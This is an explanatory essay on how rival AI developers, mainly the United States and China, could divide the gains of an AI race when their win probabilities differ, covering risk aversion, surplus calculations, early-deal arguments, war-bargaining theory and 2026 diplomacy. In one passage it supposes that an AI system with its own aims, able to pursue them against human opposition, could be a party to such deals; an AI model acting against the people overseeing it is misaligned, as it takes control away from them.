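# Bargaining under unequal win probabilities in AI development races

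## The race, the odds and the idea of dividing the prize in advance

In an AI development race, two or more parties, usually states or companies, compete to be first to build AI powerful enough to determine who holds economic and military power. They could instead agree in advance to share what the winner would gain, but the terms are harder to settle when one party is more likely to win.

Suppose one developer has an 80% chance of winning the race, another has a 20% chance, and both accept these figures. If they race without an agreement, the winner gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing. They could instead sign a contract now that gives each a fixed share of the prize, whoever wins. The second developer has an obvious interest in signing. The first will probably win anyway, so whether it should sign depends on how it values a guaranteed share against an 80% chance of the whole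 prize.

### The basic terms

A party's win probability is its chance of being first if nobody makes a deal. The party with the higher win probability is the leader and the other is the laggard. A company with the best model on the market today could still be the laggard if its rival will have far more computing power next year.

Utility is a measure of how much a party values an outcome. For most people and institutions, each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, which is called diminishing marginal utility. The first units keep a population fed and its borders safe, while the thousandth goes to something much less urgent. A party with diminishing marginal utility is risk-averse, and its utility function (the curve that relates resources to utility) is concave, meaning it flattens out as resources grow.

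The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount a party values as much as the gamble. Suppose the prize is 100 units and each developer's utility is the square root of what it holds. If they race, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, which gives it a utility of 10 (the square root of 100), and gets zero if it loses, so its expected utility is 8. A guaranteed 64 units would give it the same utility, so 64 units is its certainty equivalent. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning, so its expected utility is 2 and its certainty equivalent is 4 units.

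These two figures are the disagreement point, or what each party expects if the talks fail. They add up to 68 of the prize's 100 units, and the parties can divide the remaining 32, the surplus, however they like. Splitting the prize 80 to 20, in line with the odds, leaves both better off than racing, and so does splitting it 70 to 30. Either split would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. An even split would not be, because the leader values its chances in the race at more than 50 units.

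The surplus in this example comes entirely from risk aversion. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the leader would value the race at 80 units and the laggard at 20, leaving no surplus. The parties are "better off" only as judged before the race. A leader that signs for 80 units and then wins would have had 100 without the deal.

### Who might bargain, and over what

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a human can; Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to it.) In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner would end up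 with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both governments care mainly about the order of magnitude of what they control, each would value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even division would give each of them 5,000.

Forethought notes that the same logic could apply to companies, coalitions or individuals. An AI system with its own aims and some chance of achieving them against human opposition could in principle be a party too. The form a deal can take depends heavily on the kind of party. Companies in one country can at least try to write a contract that a court will enforce, whereas states have no court above them. Even for companies, Forethought doubts that existing law would recognise every promise of future income.

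The simplest thing for the parties to divide is money, such as a share of the winner's profits. They could also share technology, by giving the loser access to the winner's models. A laggard state may care most about security, meaning an assurance that the winner will not disarm or coerce it. Another option is to divide control over future resources, for which Forethought's illustrations include permits to capture part of the Sun's energy and titles to stars. Money can be split into any fraction, but security is probably harder to divide, because a partial assurance is of little use to a state that the winner could still disarm at will.

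Forethought's argument for acting early is the same as the argument for buying insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not after. Similarly, a power that has already pulled ahead has no reason to share with one that has fallen behind. A deal can work even if the two sides agree on the odds, as long as they are uncertain about the result. Forethought adds that the surplus from a deal shrinks, on average, as information arrives, even if neither side knows in advance which of them the news will favor.

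There is still a serious case for waiting. Many people who think about advanced AI hold that humanity should put off lasting commitments until it understands the new situation and has reflected on its values. A treaty that fixes shares of the long-run future is about as lasting as a commitment can be. Forethought accepts this drawback but still leans towards early deals between major powers, partly because a divided future concentrates less power in one place and leaves room for more than one set of values, which matters beyond the signatories' own interests. It also considers such deals the least tractable of the kinds it examines, mainly because they are hard to enforce.

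### Does the winner take everything?

The examples so far assume that the loser is left with almost nothing. The assumption goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, contrasts this view with that of sceptics, who expect any lead in AI to erode as earlier technological leads did. They argue that rivals imitate, knowledge spreads, capital moves, and large organisations are slow to turn an invention into dominance. Sytsma also cites replies to the sceptics. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even if AI progress is gradual, and Davidson argued in 2025 that faster growth alone could make one party's economy large enough for it to dominate.

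Sytsma modelled two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, to find out when an early lead lasts. Each bloc's output is *Y* = *K*^α (*XL*)^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *X* is the sophistication of its production methods, *L* is the combined labour of humans and AI, and α is capital's share of output. AI can replace human labour completely. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. These gaps can widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, which yields experience that improves the AI and earnings that pay for more hardware. Diffusion of technology and delays in investment counteract this.

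Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of the unknown quantities and found two patterns. In one, the equalising forces prevail and the follower catches up. In the other, the feedbacks pass a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, is enough to produce the second pattern, but ordinary reinvestment and learning from use can also produce it on their own. When they do, the follower can still delay or avoid the outcome by acting early, whereas intervention mostly fails once an intelligence explosion is under way.

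This makes the winner-takes-all premise no more than a serious possibility. Sytsma presents the results as structural patterns under idealised conditions, not as forecasts, and the model leaves out misuse, alignment failures and loss of control over AI. The model also concerns income, and Sytsma distinguishes the economic capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. Being richer also doesn't guarantee that the leader can take everything. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons, which would give it something to bargain with even after losing.

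The size of the gain from a deal depends heavily on this premise. If the losing developer in the earlier example imitates the winner and ends up with 25 of the 100 units, then with the same square-root utility the leader values the race at about 63 units and the laggard at about 33. The surplus falls from 32 units to about 4. If the sceptics are right about diffusion, the parties have much less to fear from racing and little reason to go through a difficult negotiation to insure against losing. A shared risk of disaster would be a separate reason to negotiate.

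### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level several times in the autumn of 2026. President Donald Trump has been consistent in public about the stakes. In mid-September, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was "leading by a lot", according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*.

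Later that month Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Citing a White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. The fact sheet also described a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

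Days afterwards, on 29 September, Trump had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. According to 聯合新聞網's *川普：誰掌握了「超級智慧」誰就贏了 不會有第二名*, a Taiwanese article that draws on Fox News, Trump said there would be one winner and one loser, with perhaps no second place, and that the United States could keep its lead by carrying on as before. By 2 October, The Star had published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

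Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, before the November round expected a mechanism for reporting incidents, not technological cooperation or broad joint governance of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion there that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. His reason was that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similarly modest aims on 10 November, including exchanging methods for testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

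Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is not publicly clear whether the Dialogue itself convened in Shenzhen. The two presidents will probably meet again in December at the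 G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have discussed accidents, testing and military control, none of which concerns dividing the gains from AI. They have announced no revenue shares, no joint ownership of technology and no assurance about what the winner would leave to the loser. The nearest thing to a transfer is the licensed sale of some Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which is ordinary trade. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new US rule tightened China's access to advanced chips on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In an interview quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent explicitly separated the military understanding from the race, in which "we must stay ahead".

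Trump's remarks amount to a blunt statement of the winner-takes-all premise. That premise gives a risk-averse party a reason to consider sharing the prize, but Trump has taken it as a reason to race harder. The two positions are easier to reconcile if he also believes the American lead is very large. In the square-root example, raising the leader's win probability from 80% to 95% cuts the surplus from sharing from 32 units to under 10, and a leader who feels sure of winning will see little point in insuring against a loss.

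## Why a certain share can be worth more than a chance at everything

In Forethought's model of the United States and China, a leader must be very sure of winning before it loses interest in sharing. As described earlier, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. An appendix to the essay extends the model from even odds to any odds. The model assumes that exactly one country wins, that both agree on the odds, and that each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

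The logarithm keeps the arithmetic simple. Winning gives a utility of 4, because 10,000 is 10 to the power of 4, and losing gives 0. A country with win probability *p* therefore expects a utility of 4*p* from racing, and its rival expects 4(1 − *p*). Raising 10 to those powers turns them back into resources, so the certainty equivalents are 10^(4*p*) and 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The surplus is what remains of the prize:

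*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

At even odds, each country values the race at 100 units, and any split that gives each more than 1% of the prize is better than racing. The table shows the effect of less even odds. Forethought gives the surpluses for 50%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the row for 80% follows from the same formulas.

| Leader's win probability | Leader's certainty equivalent | Laggard's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
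|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.7. The leader prefers this to racing as long as 4*p* is below 3.7, where *p* is its probability of winning. Both countries therefore prefer an even split when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but the split has to be uneven. If the leader has a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91% of the prize, and the laggard would accept about 0.01%. A wide range of splits would satisfy both countries, so choosing one requires a further rule.

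The 80% row deserves some suspicion. On these assumptions, a country with an 80% chance of winning everything would accept any guaranteed share above 16%. With the square-root utility used earlier, a leader with the same odds would accept only a share above 64%. The minimum acceptable share depends as much on the shape of the utility function as on the odds, and nobody has measured that shape for a government contemplating control of the future.

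### Where the gain comes from

The general result behind these numbers is Jensen's inequality. For a strictly concave utility function *u* and any uncertain quantity of resources *R*,

*u*(E[*R*]) > E[*u*(*R*)]

where E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. In words, a risk-averse party would rather have its average result for certain than take the gamble that produces that average.

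Forethought illustrates this with two parties and two equally likely futures. In one future the first party has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other the positions are reversed. With square-root utility, each party's expected utility is 7.5. If they agree to pool their resources and split them equally, each gets 62.5 units in either future, and each party's utility rises to about 7.91. The total is 125 units in both futures, so the agreement creates no resources and only removes the risk. Risk-averse parties can gain this way whenever their risks are less than perfectly correlated. A race is the extreme case, because one side wins exactly when the other loses.

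Political scientists make a similar argument about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist even for players who are indifferent to risk, because fighting costs money. Fearon adds that if both players are risk-averse, such splits would exist even if fighting were free. An AI race that carries no danger of disaster is roughly like this last case. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies similar reasoning to the future more broadly, suggesting that agents with different values who compete for power may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything.

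Without risk aversion the gain disappears, as the earlier example showed, and with linear utility the surplus is zero at every *p*.

If utility is convex, each extra unit is worth more than the last, and the parties prefer the gamble to a certain share of the same expected size. Suppose each country's utility is the square of its resources. At even odds, each would want at least 7,071 of the 10,000 units to give up the race, so no split could satisfy both. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an informal introduction to these types of preference, suggests that two such parties might still "trade" by flipping a coin weighted by their relative power and letting the winner take everything. That would avoid the losses from racing, but the loser would have a strong incentive to refuse to hand over its resources.

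Only one side needs to be risk-averse for a deal to exist. If the leader has linear utility and an 80% chance of winning, while the laggard still has logarithmic utility, the leader needs about 8,000 units and the laggard needs 6.3, leaving a surplus of nearly 2,000. Even a leader with squared utility would accept about 8,944 units, leaving roughly 1,050. These deals are possible because the laggard would rather have a small certain share than a one-in-five chance of everything, so they look much more like the laggard buying insurance from the leader than like two powers sharing the world.

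The gain is also smaller if the loser keeps a substantial amount. If the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser keeps 1,000, which is closer to what sceptics about decisive advantage expect, then with logarithmic utility and even odds each country values the race at 3,000 units. The surplus falls from 9,800 units to 4,000. Both countries prefer an even split to racing only when the leader's chance of winning is below about 73%, compared with 92% in the original model.

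### Do states, firms and founders value resources this way?

There is decent evidence that people value their own consumption in roughly the way the model assumes. Economists describe the curvature of a utility function with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of consumption. After correcting for publication bias, they put the mean at 1 in economic contexts and between 2 and 7 in financial ones. *The Marginal Utility of Income* used six happiness surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and found similar values of between 1.19 and 1.34, slightly more curved than the logarithm.

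Applying these figures directly to a race for the future would be a mistake. With a coefficient of 2, a country with a 99% chance of winning would trade its position for a guaranteed share of about 99 of the 10,000 units, and it is hard to believe that any government would do this. The estimates describe households facing ordinary changes in income, whereas the model's winner holds 10,000 times as much as its loser. Over such a range, a small change in curvature, or in what the loser has left, has a very large effect on the share a country would accept.

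*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI-driven abundance could change incentives for conflict, notes that logarithmic utility values a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year exactly as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care far more about the first. The essay therefore judges the options from where the parties stand today. If AI multiplies total resources a thousandfold, the difference between getting 50% and 90% of them looks small from that position, so securing a substantial share matters more than enlarging it. This supports sharing, although the essay also notes that some parties value power over others for its own sake, and abundance does little to satisfy them.

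Very rich parties may also stop being risk-averse. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly, while altruistic ones are satisfied slowly or not at all. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, for example, may value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. As wealth grows, spending should therefore shift towards the wants that are satisfied most slowly, which need not be altruistic. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous.

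A party could easily have both kinds of aim. Suppose the first 100 units matter a great deal to each country because they keep it secure and prosperous, and every unit after that is worth the same as the one before. Guaranteeing each country its 100 units captures all the gains from insurance, and dividing the other 9,800 would be no better for either country than racing for them. For a government with ideological ambitions, these preferences seem at least as plausible as logarithmic ones, and they favor a much more modest deal, in which the winner promises the loser a decent minimum and keeps the rest.

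Forethought accordingly expects little trade between parties whose aims are linear, unless they share some of those aims. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If they all pool their resources to produce the common good, each person gets a million times as much of it as they could produce alone, which more than makes up for valuing it less. This effect depends on having many parties. With only two countries, each would have to value the common good more than half as much as its own private good.

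A government that only cares about finishing ahead of its rival gains nothing from a certain 20%, because that share guarantees that it finishes behind, whereas racing gives it a chance of finishing ahead. Fearon's fairly weak assumption is, loosely, that states prefer half of what is at stake to an even chance of all or nothing. He compares a leader without this preference to a compulsive gambler, who accepts one bet after another until the state and regime are gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

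Some evidence suggests that governments do not always prefer the certain share. Taliaferro argues in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* (2004) that great powers often take large risks in distant regions to avoid losing relative power, status or prestige, and persist even as their losses grow. The argument draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and will gamble to avoid them. A government that already regards victory in AI as its own might see any share for its rival as a loss.

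O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, questions whether it means anything to call a state risk-averse. The term has meaning only if the goal comes in equal units, as money does, and most international decisions involve a bundle of goals that don't. The label can also depend on the unit chosen. In Forethought's model, a country is risk-averse if one counts units of resources and risk-neutral if one counts orders of magnitude, but its choices are the same either way.

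The basic case for a deal still holds, because it only requires that both sides prefer some available arrangement to the race. But neither a surplus of "6,016 units" nor an 80% share means anything until the parties agree on what a unit is.

For AI companies, the evidence is about the people who would sign an agreement. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, found that founders backed by venture capital earned an average of $4.4 million from their companies. Payoffs were so uneven, however, that someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and less than $0.7 million in savings would have been better off in a salaried job. Hall and Woodward conclude that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more savings, prefer running a company, or are optimistic about their product.

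*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, an experiment in China, compared 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta with 200 other people and found no difference in their attitude to plain risk. But the executives were more willing to accept uncertainty that came from competing with others or having to trust them. The uncertainty in an AI race is mostly about competitors, so founders are probably less receptive than most audiences to the insurance argument.

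Overall, the direction of the model's result seems right for most parties. The sizes of its surpluses shouldn't be taken literally.

### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

Forethought argues that both sides can do better by signing early, whatever the current odds are. On this view, a laggard would be mistaken to wait for its odds to improve, even if the surplus is largest at even odds.

The argument starts from the parties' shared estimate of *p*. If they reason well, they cannot expect it to drift in a particular direction. Suppose both were confident that the leader's chance would be 85% next month. They would then have no grounds for calling it 80% today. Their best guess of tomorrow's estimate is always today's, which makes *p* what mathematicians call a martingale:

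E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

The surplus is strictly concave in *p* because its second derivative, −16 ln²(10)(10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))), is always negative. Jensen's inequality therefore also applies to the surplus itself. News that moves *p* towards even odds raises the surplus by less than equally large news in the other direction lowers it.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80% today, and the next round of model releases will move it to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. Today's surplus is 8,409 units. It will fall to 6,016 if the leader's chance rises and grow to 9,353 if the leader's chance falls, an average of 7,685. Waiting therefore reduces the expected surplus by 724 units, even though there is a 50% chance that the surplus will grow.

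The leader nevertheless has a reason to wait. Its certainty equivalent is a convex function of *p*, so it rises on average as news arrives. In the example, it goes from 1,585 units to an average of 2,306. The laggard's goes from 6.3 to an average of 9.2, which is hardly worth waiting for. If each side gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus whenever they sign, the leader would get 5,789 units today and an average of 6,148 after the news. The laggard would get 4,211 today and an average of 3,852 after the news, so it would rather sign now.

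Forethought's solution is for the laggard to offer the leader a larger share in return for signing early, drawing on the surplus that delay would destroy. This works in the example, but the gain from signing early is smaller than the fall in the surplus suggests. If the parties are going to sign after the news anyway, they will still have all 10,000 units to divide, and delay changes only how much each gets. An early deal protects each side against news that would worsen its terms. With logarithmic utility, the leader would accept about 6,091 units today in place of its uncertain later share, and the laggard would give it up to about 6,241 to avoid waiting. Both gain if the leader gets an amount between those figures, so the laggard has to add at least 300 units to what the leader would otherwise have got today. The joint gain from not waiting is only about 150 units.

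Waiting is much worse if it puts the deal itself at risk. Once one side is certain to have won, the surplus is gone and the loser has nothing to offer in exchange for a share. The urgency of a deal therefore depends on how quickly news arrives and whether the leader would still negotiate after good news. In a race that a single breakthrough could decide, the parties might go from a large surplus to none with no useful opportunity to negotiate in between. The argument also depends on both sides using the same estimate of the odds. A leader has another reason to delay if it holds secret results that it expects to shift those odds.

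Forethought points out a separate reason to bargain early that doesn't depend on news. People whose wants are mostly modest can get nearly everything they care about from a bargain struck today. Once they are very rich, their only unmet wants may be those for which more resources are always better, and those are much harder to satisfy by sharing.

Early deals might also be fairer. Forethought compares them to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used in different ways. Both imagined people choosing how to arrange society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi showed that if such people maximise expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. Powers that don't know who will win the race are in a somewhat similar position. Once they find out,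 the terms will mostly reflect who can threaten whom. Even before then, the veil is only partial, as Forethought says, and at odds of 80 to 20 the powers already have a good idea of who will win.

### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The main objection to early deals is that the parties may not understand what they are trading away. Forethought worries that a party may later realise its reasoning was poor even given what it could have known at the time. This differs from buying insurance that turns out to have been unnecessary, which is a risk every buyer accepts. A country might sell most of its claim on space because it can't imagine a use for it, and then discover many. It might also sign because of moral views it later abandons. Societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for similar reasons.

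Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became extremely rich. A laggard state negotiating over the long-run future could be in a similar position to those citizens, especially if the leading state has better AI to advise it on what the resources are worth.

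One safeguard is a cap on how much can be staked. Forethought suggests that individuals should be able to stake no more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar cap on a deal between two racing countries would still preserve much of the benefit of sharing, because most of that benefit comes from the first units that reach the loser. If the winner hands over a tenth of its 10,000 units, the loser ends up with about 1,000. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each country then values its position at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 if they race without a deal. That is nearly 60% of the gain from a full division. The leader would accept this arrangement even if its chance of winning were as high as about 98%, well beyond the point at which it would refuse an even split.

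Another safeguard is an expiry date. The parties could divide only the resources they are likely to use within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let its signatories review the terms after three decades. One reason was that they could not yet tell what the continent's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks the provision may have made the treaty possible. In a race, though, an expiry date has a serious drawback. The second negotiation would reflect the balance of power at that time, so the original deal would stop insuring the laggard when it most needed insurance. Both sides might also race to be stronger by that date, which could cause the first agreement to unravel.

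Forethought also proposes clauses that void a deal if a court or an agreed future AI model finds that a party badly misjudged it. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake or gross unfairness, but poor judgement alone is rarely enough. A broader clause would need a way to tell a genuine mistake from disappointment with the result. This seems particularly difficult when the winner asks for release, since it will always have a motive to call the original terms unwise.

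In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a forum post summarising the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested taking the idea further. If the parties trust future judges enough to let them void a deal, they could also trust them with most of its content. The parties would agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to work out the terms. This reduces the danger of a foolish bargain, but it also makes each side less certain of what it will receive, and a risk-averse party bargains to gain that certainty.

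Other replies to finm questioned whether a division is the right goal. OscarD preferred a jointly built superintelligence in which both countries have influence, and was less optimistic than Forethought about a future with two powers because of the risk of war, threats and wasteful competition for resources in space. Michael Dickens argued that if the two governments were willing to cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. Such a pause could make the division less urgent, because the surplus shrinks only as the parties learn who is likely to win.

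## How shares could follow the odds: the proportional rule and its rivals

Parties that agree to divide the prize still have to decide how much each gets. In Forethought's model, when the odds are 80 to 20, both countries would rather accept any split that gives the leader between about 16% and 99.9% of the prize than race. The simplest way to choose among these splits is the proportional rule, under which each party gets a share equal to its win probability, whoever wins.

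### The weighted coin

*Even if we lose, we win*, a forum post mainly about bargains between possible AI systems, illustrates the rule with a coin toss. Alice and Bob start with $10 each, and each has utility equal to the logarithm of their bank balance. The winner of the toss gets another $10. With a fair coin, both do better if they agree beforehand that the winner pays the loser $5. For a weighted coin, the post suggests that each should pay the other in proportion to the other's chance of winning.

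Suppose the coin favours Alice by 80 to 20. If she wins she pays Bob $2, and if he wins he pays her $8. Either way, Alice ends up with $18 and Bob with $12, the same as their averages without the agreement. Alice's certainty equivalent was about $17.41 and Bob's about $11.49, so the agreement is worth 59 cents to her and 51 cents to him.

These gains are small because the loser of the toss still has $10. In Forethought's race the loser has almost nothing, so the gains are larger. The proportional rule gives the leader 8,000 units instead of a gamble it valued at 1,585, and the laggard 2,000 instead of a gamble it valued at about 6.

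To use the proportional rule, the parties only need to agree on the odds. They don't need to know each other's utility functions, because every risk-averse party prefers receiving its average result for certain to taking the gamble. No other fixed split is acceptable to every risk-averse party. If the odds are 80–20, a leader that barely minds risk will refuse anything much below 80%, and a laggard with the same attitude will refuse anything much below 20%. This seems like a substantial advantage, since attitudes to risk are hard to know.

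The post also describes the proportional division as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the other to. According to the post, both agents will adopt policies that discourage "unfair" alternatives, such as a deal on a fair coin in which Alice pays $6 when she wins and receives only $4 when she loses. The arithmetic doesn't show whether people would see the rule as fair, which depends on social norms. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, prove a similar result for two parties contesting a piece of land with diminishing returns: each prefers a share equal to its chance of winning to a winner-takes-all fight. They add that this is typically only one of a continuum of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

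### The bargaining range in the theory of war

The odds also have a special place in Fearon's model of war, even for states that don't mind risk. Let the whole of what is at stake equal 1, and suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*. Fighting costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, measured on the same scale. A then expects *p* − *c*_A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*_B, so both prefer any peaceful division in which A's share *x* satisfies

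*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B

This interval is the bargaining range. If A has an 80% chance of winning and fighting would harm each side by the equivalent of a tenth of the stake, the range runs from 70% to 90%. The odds lie inside the range whenever fighting harms both sides, and at its midpoint if it harms them equally. If it harms one side more, the midpoint shifts in the other side's favour.

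This model measures costs relative to the stakes. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other have large costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. In an AI race for control of the future, the potential gains are so large that the costs are relatively small. If each country spent 100 units on racing for 10,000, those costs would create a bargaining range of only 79% to 81%. Nearly all the room for agreement in Forethought's model therefore comes from risk aversion. If the parties are not very risk-averse and racing carries no danger of disaster, any agreement has to split the stakes nearly in proportion to the odds.

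When the range of acceptable deals is wide, the outcome depends heavily on the bargaining procedure. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a state that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a dissatisfied rival, when war would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory. The rival expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, so the state offers exactly that and keeps the entire gain from avoiding war. In Forethought's model, the leader would get 16% of the prize if the laggard could make such an offer, and 99.9% if the leader could. Agreeing on a rule for dividing the prize spares the parties a struggle over who makes the last offer.

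Stability is another argument for the proportional rule. In Powell (1996), *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, two states take turns proposing divisions of a territory, and either can attack instead of answering. Both know who would probably win, but neither knows how much the other minds fighting. Powell found that the probability of war is zero when the existing division is close to the expected outcome of fighting, and that it generally rises as the gap between them grows. This contradicts both the view that peace is safest when power is evenly balanced and the view that it is safest when one side is clearly stronger. In this model, an even balance is safest only if the existing division is also even.

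On this view, a leader with an 80% chance of winning is a more dangerous partner if its share is 50% than if its share is 80%. The analogy with AI is loose because Powell holds the distribution of power fixed and assumes that a settlement's terms don't affect it. In an AI race, the odds could change with every major model release, and a settlement that transferred chips or models would change them directly.

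### Other rules, applied to the same race

Economists have proposed several general solutions to bargaining problems, and they give very different answers for the same race. All of them start from the disagreement point, which is the utility each side expects from racing. With 10,000 units, logarithmic utility and odds of 80 to 20, that is 3.2 for the leader and 0.8 for the laggard.

The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility. If the leader receives *L* units, the product is

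(log₁₀ *L* − 3.2) × (log₁₀(10,000 − *L*) − 0.8)

It is largest when *L* is about 7,850, so the leader gets 78.5%. The leader's gain is then about 0.69 and the laggard's about 2.53.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also considers the most each party could gain, and gives each the same fraction of that maximum. The leader's best acceptable deal leaves the laggard with just its certainty equivalent and would give the leader a gain of about 0.80. The laggard's best acceptable deal would give it a gain of about 3.13. With a 74% share for the leader, each party gets about 84% of its maximum gain.

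The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility. With logarithmic utility, this means both multiply their certainty equivalents by the same factor, here about 6.3. The leader goes from 1,585 units to 9,960 and the laggard from about 6 units to 40, so the leader gets 99.6% of the prize.

The parties could instead divide the surplus equally in units of resources. Each would receive its certainty equivalent plus 4,204 units, which would give the leader 58%.

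Anbarci and colleagues also discuss the equal sacrifice solution, under which both parties give up the same amount of utility compared with their best acceptable deals. In this race, each party therefore receives the same percentage of the most it could have obtained, and the leader gets 54%.

The table compares these results with those from the opening square-root example, in which the prize is 100 units and the loser gets nothing.

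| Rule | Leader's share, logarithmic utility | Leader's share, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (equal gains in utility) | 99.6% | 88% |
| Proportional | 80% | 80% |
| Nash | 78.5% | 82% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 74% | 82% |
| Equal division of the surplus in units | 58% | 80% |
| Equal sacrifice | 54% | 76% |
| Range both parties prefer to racing | 16% to 99.9% | 64% to 96% |

At even odds, every rule in the table gives each party half. The rules differ only when one party is ahead, and they differ much more with logarithmic utility. A leader with logarithmic utility already values its position at 3.2 on a scale that ends at 4, so it has little utility left to gain, whereas the laggard has a great deal. A rule that equalises gains in utility must therefore give the laggard a tiny share, because with a larger one the laggard would gain more than the leader possibly could. A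 rule that equalises gains in units gives the laggard far more, because the leader's certainty equivalent is only 1,585 units. The leader keeps that modest head start, and the parties split the rest evenly.

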